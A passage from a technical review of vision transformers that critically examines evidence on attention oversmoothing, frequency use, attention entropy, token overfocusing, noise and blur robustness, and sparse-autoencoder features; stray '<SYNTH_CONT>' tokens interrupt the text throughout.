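*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) proved a general version of this. Repeatedly applying any matrix with positive entries and rows that add up to one leaves a constant pattern unchanged and shrinks everything else towards zero. If a model kept applying the same attention matrix, all tokens would converge on a single value, whatever the queries and keys were. The proof extends to layers with different matrices, because the product of those matrices also has positive entries and rows that add up to one.

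The theorem uses "low-pass" in an unusual sense, however. Wang and colleagues count everything except the average over all tokens as high-frequency, even a slow gradient from the top of the image to the bottom. Shuffling the tokens wouldn't change the total high-frequency content. In the four-token example, the coarse step 1, 1, −1, −1 shrinks to a fifth of its size, just as the fine alternation does.

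The theorem also describes a limit, whereas ViT-B/16 applies each of its 12 layers only once. A single attention step can also turn a coarse pattern into a fine one. For example, if the two middle tokens in the pattern 1, 1, −1, −1 attend almost entirely to each other, and each outer token to itself, the result is close to 1, −1, 1, −1.

### How much one attention layer must smooth

Wang and colleagues also give a bound for a single layer. Let $\mathrm{HC}[X]$ be the token matrix $X$ after subtracting the average over tokens, and let $\alpha$ be the largest absolute score that enters the softmax. For $n$ tokens and a value matrix $W_V$,

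$$\lVert \mathrm{HC}[\mathrm{SA}(X)]\rVert_F\le\sqrt{\frac{n\,e^{2\alpha}}{e^{2\alpha}+n-1}}\;\lVert W_V\rVert_2\,\lVert \mathrm{HC}[X]\rVert_F$$

The left side measures how much the tokens differ after attention, and $\lVert W_V\rVert_2$ is the most that the value matrix can stretch a vector. For the 197 tokens of ViT-B/16, the square root takes these values:

| Largest score $\alpha$ | Square-root factor |
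|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 6.6 |
| 3 | 11.5 |
| No limit | 14.0 |

The factor never falls below 1. When $\alpha=0$, attention is uniform and every token receives the same average, so the outputs are identical. The bound still allows all of the original variation (times the stretch of $W_V$). It is loose because the proof uses separate worst cases for the attention matrix and for subtracting the average, even though the two cancel when $\alpha=0$.

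The bound is more realistic when attention is concentrated. If one token differs from 196 identical ones, and half of all the tokens put nearly all their attention weight on it, the total variation rises about sevenfold. That is half the maximum the bound allows, and a large increase for an operation that the theorem classifies as low-pass.

The bound therefore guarantees shrinkage only if the value matrix is small. Wang and colleagues point out that $\lVert W_V\rVert_2<1/\sqrt{n}$ is always small enough, which for 197 tokens means a norm below 0.071. But a value matrix that small would also shrink the average over tokens, so the guarantee has little to do with frequency.

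### Skip connections and MLP layers

In Wang and colleagues' bound, the skip connection, which adds attention's output to the existing token, raises the layer's factor from $c$ to $1+c$. The MLP, the small network that processes each token separately, multiplies the bound by the largest factor by which it can stretch a difference between tokens. Wang and colleagues conclude that both components slow the loss of variation but can't reverse it, because they amplify all frequencies equally.

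An upper bound can't establish this. If the bound is above 1, the variation may grow, shrink or stay the same. *Setting the Record Straight* addresses the question more directly, for a simplified transformer that repeats one attention layer with its skip connection. In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (2024), the growth of each pattern depends on

$$1+\lambda^{H}\lambda^{A}$$

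where $\lambda^{A}$ is an eigenvalue of the attention matrix (the factor by which attention multiplies that pattern) and $\lambda^{H}$ is an eigenvalue of the combined value and output weights. In the four-token example, $\lambda^{A}$ is 1 for the constant pattern and 0.2 for the alternating one. If $\lambda^{H}=1$, the layer multiplies the constant pattern by 2 and the alternating one by 1.2, so the tokens become relatively more alike. If $\lambda^{H}=-0.5$, the factors are 0.5 and 0.9, and the tokens become relatively less alike, although the attention matrix is the same. *Graph Convolutions Enrich the Self-Attention in Transformers!* (2023) cites both results, and they are compatible: attention on its own averages, but a transformer isn't inherently a low-pass filter.

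Trained ViTs do seem to smooth their tokens somewhat, and this seems to reduce their accuracy slightly. Wang and colleagues removed components from DeiT-S, a small ViT trained on ImageNet, and found that the variation among tokens fell exponentially with depth when there were no skip connections. Removing skip connections badly damages a trained model, so this result is weak evidence about how intact models behave. But variation also fell in the deeper layers of the intact model, and it fell faster in a 24-layer version. When they added adjustable weights for the average and for the variation, training gave more weight to the variation, and the accuracy of the 12-layer model rose from 79.8% to 80.9%.

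Park and Kim, in *How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (2022), measured the amplitude of the highest spatial frequency in the token grid, where features alternate from one token to the next. Attention layers almost always lowered this amplitude and MLPs raised it, which contradicts the claim that MLPs amplify all frequencies equally.

The patch tokens also stay distinct for longer than the theorem might suggest. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What Do Vision Transformers Learn?*, found that patch tokens in a ViT-B/16 keep information about their own location until the last layer, which acts much like average pooling. When they applied the model's final classifier to single patch tokens after that layer, instead of to the class token, accuracy still averaged 75.75%, against 84.20% for the normal model. By then, almost every token therefore describes the whole image.

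### Frequency across tokens and across pixels

Even a ViT that smoothed its tokens heavily wouldn't necessarily lose fine detail from the photograph. ViT-B/16 has a 14 × 14 grid of patches, so values can alternate across tokens at most 7 times per image, with a high value in one patch and a low value in the next. Each cycle of that pattern spans 32 pixels. The tabby's hairs, at 56 cycles per image, are far too fine to be represented this way, and its stripes, at 8 cycles, are slightly too fine.

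The hairs enter the model as differences between pixels within a patch. The patch embedding converts these differences into the 768 numbers of one token. Attention then averages whole tokens and has no operation that blurs the pixels inside a patch.

Suppose one of the 768 numbers is high whenever a patch contains something fur-like. It will be high all over the cat's side, and a value that is the same in many neighbouring tokens is what averaging preserves best. Averaging would instead blur the border between the fur patches and the wall patches, which is part of the cat's global shape. The theorem thus gives more reason to expect a ViT to lose the outline than to lose the fur. (This assumes that the number registers the presence of fur. If it depended on the exact position of each hair, it would vary from patch to patch and averaging would cancel it.)

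There is some direct evidence that tokens encode such patterns. *AttentionViz* (2023), which presents a tool for visualising attention, tested a ViT with 32-pixel patches on images of plain waves with different frequencies and angles. In one attention head, the queries and keys separated the tokens by frequency along one axis and by angle along the other. This head was found by browsing through plots, so the result shows that a ViT can encode these properties, but not how often it uses them.

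### The filtering experiments of 2022

Filtering the photographs themselves avoids the confusion between tokens and pixels. Bai and colleagues suspected that ViTs use high frequencies less than CNNs do, so they compared a ViT-B/16 with two ResNets trained with the same augmentations. On the unfiltered ImageNet validation set, the ViT reached 82.0% accuracy, ResNet-50 79.8% and ResNet-101 81.6%.

They then filtered the validation set with filters of different sizes and plotted each model's accuracy. The ViT did better than the ResNets on low-pass images and worse on high-pass images. The ViT was the most accurate model on the original images, so its lower accuracy on high-pass images can't be due to it being a weaker classifier overall.

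In both tests, a larger filter size keeps more of the image, but the low-pass filter keeps the lowest frequencies first and the high-pass filter keeps the highest first. At 224 pixels, a high-pass filter of size $S$ removes everything up to $(224-S)/2$ cycles. The tabby's hairs would remain only at sizes above 112, and smaller sizes leave only finer detail. A high-pass filter also removes the image's average brightness, so these pictures are very unlike ordinary photographs.

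Ghiasi and colleagues used only low-pass filters and compared several pretrained ViTs and ResNets. As the filter removed more detail, the ResNets' accuracy fell steeply, while the ViTs' accuracy fell much less. Like Bai and colleagues, they published these accuracies as curves. Their models came from different public collections and did not share a training recipe, so the gap may not be due to architecture.

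The two groups agree on the direction of the result but interpret it differently. Bai and colleagues associate high frequencies with local structures such as edges and lines, so they see a ViT weakness in local detail. Ghiasi and colleagues call the same frequencies textural and conclude that CNNs depend more on texture. A low-pass filter, like blur, both removes fine texture and softens edges, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between these interpretations.

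Bai and colleagues' other comparisons show how far training can change the result. They trained the same ViT-B with different augmentations:

| Augmentation | What it does to training images | Unfiltered accuracy | Rank on low-pass images | Rank on high-pass images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | Pastes part of one image into another | 80.8% | 1 | 3 |
| Mixup | Blends two images | 79.9% | 2 | 2 |
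| RandAugment | Applies random alterations | 78.8% | 3 | 1 |

Without any of them, the model reached 76.7%. Training ViT-B to imitate a CNN raised its accuracy from 82.0% to 83.6%, and most of the improvement was on high frequencies. Pre-training on a larger version of ImageNet also helped with high frequencies. All these models use the same kind of attention, so attention alone doesn't determine which frequencies a ViT uses.

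Architecture still matters, because three later transformers with convolution-like operations or features at several scales did about as well as ViT-B on low-pass images and better on high-pass ones. Bai and colleagues cite the theorem and suggest that ViT-B may do worse on high-pass images because attention repeatedly applies a low-pass filter. This explanation is doubtful because of the difference between tokens and pixels. A plain ViT's large patches could be the cause instead, and the filtering curves don't show which explanation is right.

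### Frequency information from layer to layer

Kitessa and Zhao (2026), in *Beyond Compression*, examined the internals of two CLIP ViTs and DINOv2, a ViT trained on images without labels or captions. They used 10,000 photographs from ImageNet and 10,000 from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. They converted each photograph to greyscale and divided its spectrum into 12 frequency bands. At 224 pixels, the tabby's stripes fall in band 5 and its hairs in band 10.

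For each band, Kitessa and Zhao calculated its share of the photograph's total energy. They then fitted a linear regression that predicts this share from the activity at one stage of the frozen model, using 80% of the photographs, and tested it on the rest. The correlation between predicted and true shares measures what they call spectral accessibility. The averages over the 12 bands on ImageNet were:

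| Model | Patch embedding | Intermediate layer | Last layer | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.331 | 0.714 | 0.520 | 0.518 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 0.260 | 0.761 | 0.568 | 0.562 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B | 0.375 | 0.754 | 0.595 | 0.508 |

Accessibility rose in every band up to the intermediate layer, then fell by 17% to 27% before the last layer, by roughly the same amount across the spectrum. This pattern doesn't fit a ViT that gradually filters out fine detail, in which accessibility would fall with depth, and most in the high bands. The exact position of the peak is unclear, because the paper's text places the intermediate stage halfway through the network, but its table gives block 11 for both CLIP models, one of which has only 12 blocks.

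Kitessa and Zhao attribute the low values at the patch embedding to the small area each patch covers and to low-pass filtering by the embedding, but their method could also produce low values. They averaged the embeddings over all patches, which cancels the responses to hairs in different positions. The embedding is also linear, while energy depends on squares. Swapping light and dark in a photograph reverses the embedding's response to each pattern but leaves the energy of nearly every band unchanged, so a linear regression could hardly recover the energy even if the tokens contained every pixel.

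Another problem is that CLIP's output is shorter than the last layer's vector (768 numbers instead of 1,024 in the larger model), and any shortening loses some information. As a control, Kitessa and Zhao shortened the same vectors with 20 random projections and averaged the loss. CLIP's learned projection lost about as much as the random ones, differing by no more than about 3.5% in any band. The learned projection therefore doesn't particularly favor coarse or fine detail.

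For DINOv2, the output has as many dimensions as the last layer's vector, so the control is a random rotation. Rotating the vector doesn't change what this kind of regression can predict from it, so the control subtracts nothing. The reported loss of roughly 10% to 22% is a real difference between the class token and the average of the patch tokens in the last layer, but the control adds no support for it.

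These results concern what the vectors encode rather than what the model relies on. A vector may encode how much fine detail a photograph contains without encoding whether that detail is fur or gravel. The frequency bands' shares add up to one, so they aren't independent, and a regression could partly predict the share of fine detail from the share of coarse detail. Still, these measurements fit badly with an account in which attention steadily removes the photograph's high frequencies.

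### From low-pass attention to noise resistance

Ignoring fine detail could help a ViT resist noise. White noise spreads its energy evenly over all 50,176 waves, and only 1,681 of them have 20 cycles or fewer in each direction. A model that ignored the rest would discard about 97% of the noise energy and keep about 98% of the energy of a large, sharp edge. Averaging gave the matched filter the same advantage within a patch.

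The theorem gives no reason to think that ViTs do this, because it concerns differences between tokens. The filtering experiments are more relevant, and they suggest that some ViTs need fine detail less than some CNNs do. But removing high frequencies only tests whether a model can manage without fine detail. A model that manages without it can still respond strongly to false detail, which researchers test by adding noise.

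A model can do well on images without high frequencies and still be sensitive to noise at those frequencies. Bai and colleagues' ViT-B beat the ResNets on low-pass images, but when they added single waves of fixed strength to the photographs, it was highly sensitive to the high-frequency ones. ("High" here means at most 31 cycles in each direction, which is coarser than the tabby's hairs.) Park and Kim reported that a ViT was vulnerable to low-frequency noise and a ResNet to high-frequency noise. The findings may be compatible, since Bai and colleagues compared their ViT with another ViT in this test, not with a ResNet. A ViT could be highly sensitive to high-frequency noise but still less sensitive to it than a ResNet.

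Park and Kim also equate low frequencies with shape and high frequencies with texture, but this can't be right, because an edge contains both low and high frequencies. Even if it were right, there would still be no direct evidence that a ViT resists noise *because* it makes little use of texture. Testing that would require changing how much a ViT uses texture, keeping everything else the same, and measuring its accuracy under noise.

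Bai and colleagues improved ViT-B's use of high frequencies and made it more robust to corruptions. For the first 200 of 300 passes through the training set, they trained it partly on adversarial perturbations of at most 2/255 per colour value. Its mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 46.4% to 42.2%, and the error also fell for the other seven transformers they tested. The trained ViT-B was less sensitive to waves added to images, especially high-frequency ones.

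If neglect of high frequencies were the main source of robustness, this training should have made the model less robust. However, the experiment changed more than the model's use of fine detail. Training on perturbed images could itself build tolerance to noise, and accuracy on clean images rose from 82.0% to 83.2%. Perturbing only the highest frequencies, above 107 cycles, gave most of that gain (83.0%), while perturbing only frequencies of 5 cycles or fewer gave none (81.9%).

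## How noise and blur change attention and internal features

Accuracy on corrupted photographs shows that a ViT failed, but not what went wrong inside it. Noise or blur changes the tokens, which changes the attention weights and the mixture of information that reaches the class token. Several groups have measured these changes in the attention weights or in the features that the tokens encode.

### Attention entropy

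For token $i$ in one head, with attention weights $A_{ij}$ over $N$ tokens, the spread of attention, or attention entropy, is

$$H_i=-\sum_{j=1}^{N}A_{ij}\ln A_{ij}$$

Attention entropy is measured in nats because it is calculated with the natural logarithm. In ViT-B/16, it ranges from 0, when a token attends to only one token, to $\ln 197\approx 5.28$ nats, when it attends equally to all 197 tokens.

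Suppose instead that ten tokens share 90% of the attention equally, and the other 187 share the remaining 10%. Each of the ten then has a weight of 0.09 and each of the others about 0.000535, so

$$H=-10\,(0.09\ln 0.09)-187\,(0.000535\ln 0.000535)\approx 2.17+0.75=2.92$$

An entropy of 2.92 is about what a token would have if it attended equally to 18 or 19 tokens and gave the rest no weight, since $e^{2.92}\approx 18.5$. The 187 minor tokens contribute a quarter of the total entropy, although each has almost no weight.

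*Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026) averages the entropy over all tokens and divides it by $\ln N$, so the result ranges from 0 to 1 for any number of patches. The example above would score 0.55.

When a layer has several heads, averaging their entropies can give a different result from averaging their attention weights and then computing the entropy. If each of 12 heads gave all its attention to a different token, the mean entropy would be 0. Averaging the attention weights first would give twelve equal weights and an entropy of $\ln 12\approx 2.48$. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) describes a modified DINOv2 whose individual heads had lower entropy than the original's, while the attention averaged over heads still had high entropy.

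Entropy also doesn't measure *where* attention goes. If noise moved the 90% from ten patches of cat to ten patches of wall, the entropy would still be 2.92. Cosine similarity does reflect the move. It would be only about 0.01 between the old and new weights, where 1 means that they are proportional. Whether low or high entropy is better depends on the task, according to *DnA* (2026), a paper on removing noise from attention.

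### One ViT fine-tuned on blur and on noise

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, compared a ViT's internal activity before and after training on corrupted images. The corruptions were Gaussian blur and Gaussian noise, rather than the adversarial attacks the title suggests.

They started from a ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k and then trained on ImageNet. They made six corrupted versions of 10,000 ImageNet validation photographs and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each, for up to 10 passes through the images. Three versions had blur with widths of 1, 2 and 4 pixels, and three had noise at ImageNet-C severities 1, 2 and 4. On a 224-pixel image, a 4-pixel blur would erase the tabby's hairs but leave about two-thirds of the stripes' amplitude.

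On 1,000 new blurred photographs, the models performed as follows:

| Model | Correct label ranked first | In the top 5 | In the top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 64.9% | 86.0% | 90.3% |
| Fine-tuned on 1-pixel blur | 72.5% | 90.5% | 94.1% |
| Fine-tuned on 2-pixel blur | 74.4% | 92.2% | 95.3% |
| Fine-tuned on 4-pixel blur | 75.3% | 92.9% | 95.4% |

The gain of 10.4 points at the strongest setting is too large to be due to the particular 1,000 photographs used. The differences between the three fine-tuned models are less certain, because each accuracy has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Gao and colleagues report the same upward trend for noise.

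They interpret the results as a gain in certainty, because first-place accuracy rose most and the models had similar top-10 accuracy. But first-place accuracy also had the most room to rise. First-place errors fell by 30% and top-10 errors by 53%, so for many photographs the base model hadn't ranked the right answer in its top 10. The models' confidence matched their accuracy about as well as before. The calibration error, the average gap between the two, was 0.054 before fine-tuning and 0.055 after training on the strongest blur.

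Models trained on blur showed little or no change in accuracy on noisy images, and vice versa. Accuracy on clean images also stayed about the same. The 10,000 extra photographs therefore can't explain the gains on the corruption each model was trained on, since they should have helped on clean images too.

Training on blur didn't help the ViT with noise, which also counts against the idea that it taught the model to use outlines in general. Both corruptions usually hide fine texture and leave large, high-contrast outlines visible, so a general use of outlines should have helped at least a little with noise. Perhaps the model instead learned how outlines look after blurring, when brightness changes gradually rather than abruptly at an edge. That would be little use on an image full of false detail. Gao and colleagues describe blur as low-frequency and noise as high-frequency, although white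 noise isn't confined to high frequencies.

They also applied the model's final classifier to the class token after each layer, a method known as the logit lens, to see when the correct label first appeared. The models began with about the same probability for the correct class, and those trained on the strongest corruption overtook the others in the middle to late layers. Among photographs that a model labelled correctly at some layer, the correct label appeared earlier after fine-tuning, and this effect was clearer for blur than for noise.

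The fine-tuned ViT may recognise a blurred cat sooner, or fine-tuning may only have made the form in which earlier class tokens contain the answer more similar to the final one. The classifier was trained on the class token after the last layer, so an earlier class token may already contain the answer in a form that the classifier can't use.

### Entropy from layer to layer

Gao and colleagues averaged attention entropy over all heads and tokens in each layer and plotted how it differed between original and corrupted images, but their description of these plots is self-contradictory.

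They interpret the entropy difference in two ways that require opposite orders of subtraction. In the early layers, they report a negative difference for both corruptions and say this suggests that attention is more concentrated for the corrupted images, which follows only if they subtracted the original image's entropy from the corrupted image's. For blur, they report that the difference is highest in the base model and infer that its entropy on blurred images is lower, which would require subtracting the blurred image's entropy from the original's. The captions don't specify the order, and the text gives no entropy values that would settle it.

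| Finding | If the difference is corrupted minus original | If it is original minus corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| Negative in early layers | Corruption narrows attention | Corruption widens attention |
| Positive in later layers | Corruption widens attention | Corruption narrows attention |
| Highest in the base model (blur) | Fine-tuning makes attention on blurred images relatively narrower | Fine-tuning makes it relatively wider |

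Gao and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on blur may help the model focus on more specific patches. This conclusion and their remark about the early layers both fit the middle column, so that order seems more likely, but this is still a guess.

Some of the result holds regardless of the order of subtraction. Corruption shifts the spread of attention in one direction in early layers and in the opposite direction in later ones. In layers where the difference is positive for every model, blur changes the spread of attention less in the fine-tuned models than in the base model. Under noise, the base model differs noticeably from the fine-tuned models only around layers 2 to 5, and the gap shrinks after that.

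The averages also show very little about the class token, which determines the label but makes up only about half a percent of each average.

In *Interleaved Noise Injection Improves Clean, Corrupted, and OOD Performance*, Wiemann, Melchior and Saydjari (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on ImageNet and added noise to the images in one of every five passes. After training with Gaussian noise, the class token's attention in the last layer looked more uniform, though the evidence for this is only a handful of example maps. Gao and colleagues concluded the opposite for blur, but the two results needn't conflict, since they concern different corruptions and different tokens.

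### Token overfocusing

An attention map is a square grid in which each row shows how one token distributes its attention. *Robustifying Token Attention for Vision Transformers* (Guo, Stutz and Schiele, 2023) reports that the maps of several transformers have strong vertical lines, because each token attends to only a few tokens and nearly all attend to the same few. Guo and colleagues call this token overfocusing and suspect it makes ViTs fragile, because a corruption that disturbs those few tokens would affect all the others.

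Their main example was FAN-B-Hybrid, a transformer that was among the most robust at the time. Adding Gaussian noise to an image could completely change which tokens received the most attention. To measure this across ImageNet, they computed the cosine similarity between the attention maps of each clean image and its corrupted copy, for every layer and head. They report that the similarity was very low for the standard model.

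They then tried two remedies. One, token-aware average pooling (TAP), mixes each token with its neighbours before the attention step. It averages over neighbours at several distances, and a small predictor determines how much of each average to use and can leave the token unchanged. More tokens then carry useful information, so attention is less likely to concentrate on a few.

The other remedy, the attention diversification loss (ADL), adds a penalty during training when tokens attend to the same places. It first sets every attention weight below $2/N$ to zero. In one layer, the penalty is then

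$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{ADL}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\cos\left(\hat A_i,\bar A\right)$$

where $\hat A_i$ is the remaining attention of token $i$ and $\bar A$ is the average over all tokens. If all tokens have the same attention, the penalty is 1. If each of 196 tokens attends only to itself, it is $1/\sqrt{196}$, or about 0.07.

With both remedies, FAN-B-Hybrid's mean corruption error on ImageNet-C fell from 46.1% to 43.7%, while its accuracy on clean images rose from 83.9% to 84.3%. The error also fell by 1.9 to 2.5 points in three other transformers. The gains for FAN-B-Hybrid varied greatly between corruptions, as these error rates relative to AlexNet show:

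| Corruption | Standard model | With TAP | With ADL | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 40.1 | 36.0 | 35.6 | 33.9 |
| Shot noise | 39.3 | 36.3 | 35.6 | 34.2 |
| Impulse noise | 36.8 | 34.2 | 33.5 | 32.0 |
| Defocus blur | 51.6 | 52.7 | 50.8 | 51.3 |
| Glass blur | 64.0 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 61.5 |
| Motion blur | 47.5 | 45.7 | 45.5 | 44.8 |
| Zoom blur | 55.0 | 54.9 | 54.5 | 54.4 |

Together, the remedies lowered the error by an average of 5.3 points for noise and 1.5 for blur. On its own, TAP slightly raised the error for defocus and glass blur. Part of its benefit may therefore come from averaging neighbouring tokens rather than from reducing overfocusing, since averaging cancels some of the noise but can't restore detail that a blur has removed. Plain average pooling, with no predictor, also lowered the mean corruption error a little (to 45.6% with a 3 by 3 window), though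 it reduced accuracy on clean images. Averaging can't explain the results for ADL, which does no pooling and helped even more with noise.

The attention maps were also much more stable with ADL, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the penalty pushed each token to attend mostly to itself. This makes attention depend less on the image. If a token attended only to itself, its attention would be the same for every image, with a cosine similarity of 1. The lower error rates show that the models improved, but not that stable attention was the reason.

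### Changing the attention and nothing else

Ponnock (2026) points out in *What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* that "overfocusing" combines how sharply each token concentrates its attention with how much different tokens attend to the same places. Entropy measures only the first. In the earlier example, the average entropy would be 2.92 whether every token attended to the same ten tokens or each attended to a different ten.

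Ponnock tested whether the second property affects robustness. He trained small ViTs from random weights on 100 ImageNet classes and made them copy the attention maps of a pretrained teacher. The copies were nearly exact, with an average divergence from the teacher's attention of 0.017 nats, compared with 1.65 nats for models fine-tuned from the teacher's weights.

Ponnock then added the ADL penalty at four strengths. As the penalty grew, the tokens' attention overlapped less, until the overlap had fallen halfway from the copied models' level to the fine-tuned models' level. The sharpness of each token's attention didn't change, and he detected no change in the models' robustness.

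Ponnock mainly measured robustness on sketches, artworks, difficult photographs and a fresh set of ordinary ones, so Ponnock's result doesn't refute Guo and colleagues' results for noise. But Guo and colleagues reported gains on some of the same collections. With ADL alone, FAN-B-Hybrid's accuracy on artworks and other renditions rose from 52.7% to 54.2%, while its accuracy on clean images barely changed. The models differed in size, design and training data, and Ponnock's were also trained to keep the teacher's attention. ADL may help only some architectures, or it may help by changing the features a model learns rather than through the overlap itself.

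Other results from the same experiments suggest that features affect robustness. Ponnock's copied models at first seemed less robust than the fine-tuned ones, but the gap shrank as they trained longer. When he let them finish training, it fell below his threshold in two of three runs. Their attention hardly changed during the additional training, so something else in the models must have improved.

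### Other attention formulas

Designers can also prevent overfocusing with a different attention formula. The softmax makes each row of the attention map add up to 1 but doesn't limit the column sums, which are the total attention each token receives. If all 197 tokens gave 9% of their attention to each of the same ten tokens, each of the ten would receive a total of 17.7. *Doubly stochastic* attention rescales rows and columns in turn until both add up to 1, so no token can receive more than about 1 in total.

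Tamayo-Rousseau, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Attention Matters*, compared this formula with the softmax and three others. They trained ViTs on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (32 × 32 pixel images in 10 and 100 classes) and on Imagenette, a 10-class subset of ImageNet. They first tried Gaussian noise, but it produced no significant differences between the formulas, so they switched to fog. The published figures are therefore for fog, although the paper's subtitle mentions robustness "to noise".

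When they trained on clean images and tested on foggy ones, the softmax and doubly stochastic models did about equally well:

| Dataset | Softmax: clean | Softmax: fog | Retained | Doubly stochastic: clean | Doubly stochastic: fog | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.6% | 67.0% | 75.6% | 88.0% | 67.2% | 76.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 65% | 33.5% | 51.5% | 59.2% | 29% | 49.0% |
| Imagenette | 77% | 63% | 81.8% | 75.3% | 63.5% | 84.3% |

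Doubly stochastic attention has a clearer lead over softmax attention when the training images are foggy too. It then retained 95.5% of its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, 81.9% on CIFAR-100 and 99.9% on Imagenette, compared with 92.0%, 80.0% and 94.8% for softmax. But a model trained on foggy images can learn what fog looks like, so these results measure how well it adapts to fog more than how well it handles an unfamiliar corruption.

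Tamayo-Rousseau and colleagues conclude that doubly stochastic attention is the most robust and that linear attention, an approximation that needs less computation, is best avoided. The first conclusion is too strong because the differences are small and come from three small datasets, with no measure of variation between training runs. The evidence against linear attention comes from models trained on foggy images that scored 1.0% on CIFAR-10, where guessing would score 10%. The researchers attribute this to unstable gradients, and a result so far below chance looks like a failure of training.

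The preliminary test with Gaussian noise may be the more informative result, although the paper reports no figures for it. If limiting how much attention each token receives protected strongly against noise, the benefit should have appeared in that test.

### Sparse autoencoders

Attention weights show how tokens mix, but not what the tokens encode. A single number among a token's 768 is usually hard to interpret, because it responds to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small extra network that tries to rewrite the token in a more readable form. It learns a long list of directions $d_i$, many more than 768, and approximates each token $x$ as

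$$x\approx b+\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i$$

where $b$ is a fixed offset and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of feature $i$, which is never negative. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total strength of the features, so most should be zero for any one token. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers usually look at the photographs that activate it most. A feature that is strongest on spaniels, terriers and poodles might reasonably get the name "furry dog".

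Some SAEs limit the number of active features directly. A TopK SAE, which *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) applies to each layer of a ViT, keeps only the $k$ strongest features of each token. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so a complicated patch can use more features than a blank one.

Gao and colleagues trained a standard SAE and a BatchTopK SAE on the second-to-last layer of their models. Each SAE had 24,576 features, 32 times the number of dimensions in a token. They compared the features of each patch in a sharp photograph with those of the same patch after blurring. The distribution of cosine similarities was nearly identical in the base model and the model trained on 4-pixel blur. They conclude that the gain in accuracy may not depend on fundamental changes in what the model represents.

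This is a reasonable reading, but the test could easily miss a change that mattered. The fine-tuned model answered correctly on about a tenth more of the photographs, so a large change on those could be hard to see in a distribution over all patches. The comparison also leaves out the class token, which the label depends on. Finally, two models can have the same amount of similarity between sharp and blurred images while using different features.

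### Features in shuffled images and pure noise

In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used SAEs to study what a transformer represents when its input has little or no meaning. Their image model was a CLIP ViT-B/32, and they trained a separate SAE for each of its 12 layers. Each SAE has 49,152 features, which they call concepts.

For one experiment, they cut ImageNet photographs into squares of 28, 56 or 112 pixels, shuffled the squares, and counted the active features. The largest effect was in layer 6:

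| Input | Active features, layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary photographs | 965.2 | 966.4 | 1006.6 |
| Shuffled 112-pixel squares | 966.9 | 974.2 | 1005.9 |
| Shuffled 56-pixel squares | 969.0 | 987.5 | 1005.8 |
| Shuffled 28-pixel squares | 973.1 | 1004.3 | 1006.9 |

The largest increase in any ViT layer was 38 active features, or about 4%, and most other layers hardly changed. Suresh and colleagues call the increase dramatic and infer that a ViT imposes more structure on an image as its real structure disappears. "Dramatic" better fits the language model they also tested, where shuffling single words raised the number of active features in one layer from about 68 to 149.

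The seams between the shuffled squares could explain at least some of the extra features. This model's patches are 32 pixels wide, so the squares don't line up with them. On a 224-pixel image, shuffling 28-pixel squares puts a horizontal and a vertical seam inside every one of the 49 patches. With 56-pixel squares, 33 patches contain a seam, and with 112-pixel squares, 13 do. The number of extra features also falls as the squares get larger, from 38 to 21 to 8. The ViT may therefore be responding to real edges that the shuffling added, rather than generating meaning to replace what the shuffling removed.

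The SAEs are also not very sparse. About 966 features are active at layer 6, which is more than the 768 numbers the SAEs are supposed to simplify. It is hard to know whether another 38 active features mean that the model has detected 38 more things.

The number of active features is somewhat related to the model's errors. Suresh and colleagues used this number at layer 6 to predict which of 9,000 photographs the model would mislabel. Given one mislabelled and one correctly labelled photograph, their classifier ranked them in the right order about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On shuffled images, the figure was 61%.

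For the other image experiment, they made 1.3 million images of pure Gaussian noise and trained new SAEs on the model's responses to them. After rescaling, the noise had a standard deviation of about 0.17 around mid-grey, close to the level ImageNet-C adds to photographs at severity 3. To interpret each feature, they collected the 16 ImageNet photographs that activated it most. They counted the feature as interpretable if the average similarity between those photographs' labels, measured with CLIP's text vectors, was above 0.75.

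Many features passed. The examples from early layers respond mainly to position and texture, and objects appear further up:

| Layer | Photographs that activated example features most |
|---|---|
| 3 | Dishrags and other repetitive patterns; birds in front of water |
| 4 | Folded fabric; mesh; grass |
| 5 | Clouds and water; soft, lumpy food; printed text |
| 6 | Furry dogs; cheeseburgers; watermarks |
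| 8 | Dog ears; fingers holding something; odometers |
| 12 | Elephants; cat faces; jack-o'-lanterns |

As a stricter test, they added a feature's direction to the model's activity while it processed 32 unrelated photographs. They counted the feature as steerable if all 32 photographs then received the label associated with it. Some features also passed this test, particularly in the early and middle layers.

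These tests don't establish that the ViT detects cats in noise. The SAE found directions along which the model's responses to noise vary, and the label "cat face" comes from the photographs that lie furthest along one of them. The noise images may lie only a little way along it. Steering shows that a large push in that direction can change the label of a photograph, but not that noise produces such a push. Even a random direction might produce a fairly consistent set of photographs, because the space is already organised by category.

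The lists of features also depended on the SAEs' random initialization. When Suresh and colleagues trained a second set of SAEs on the same noise from a different random start, the two sets shared 35% of their features in the first three layers, 14% in layers 5 and 6, and 25% in later layers. The researchers interpret the dip as a sign that the middle layers explore many possible interpretations, but the SAEs' features could also be less reliable there.

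Unlike ImageNet-C, neither experiment adds gradually increasing noise to photographs. Shuffling destroys an image's layout but keeps most of its texture, and the pure noise images never contained an object. These results therefore don't show whether the number of active features would rise as a photograph became noisier.

### Why an attention map doesn't reveal the deciding feature

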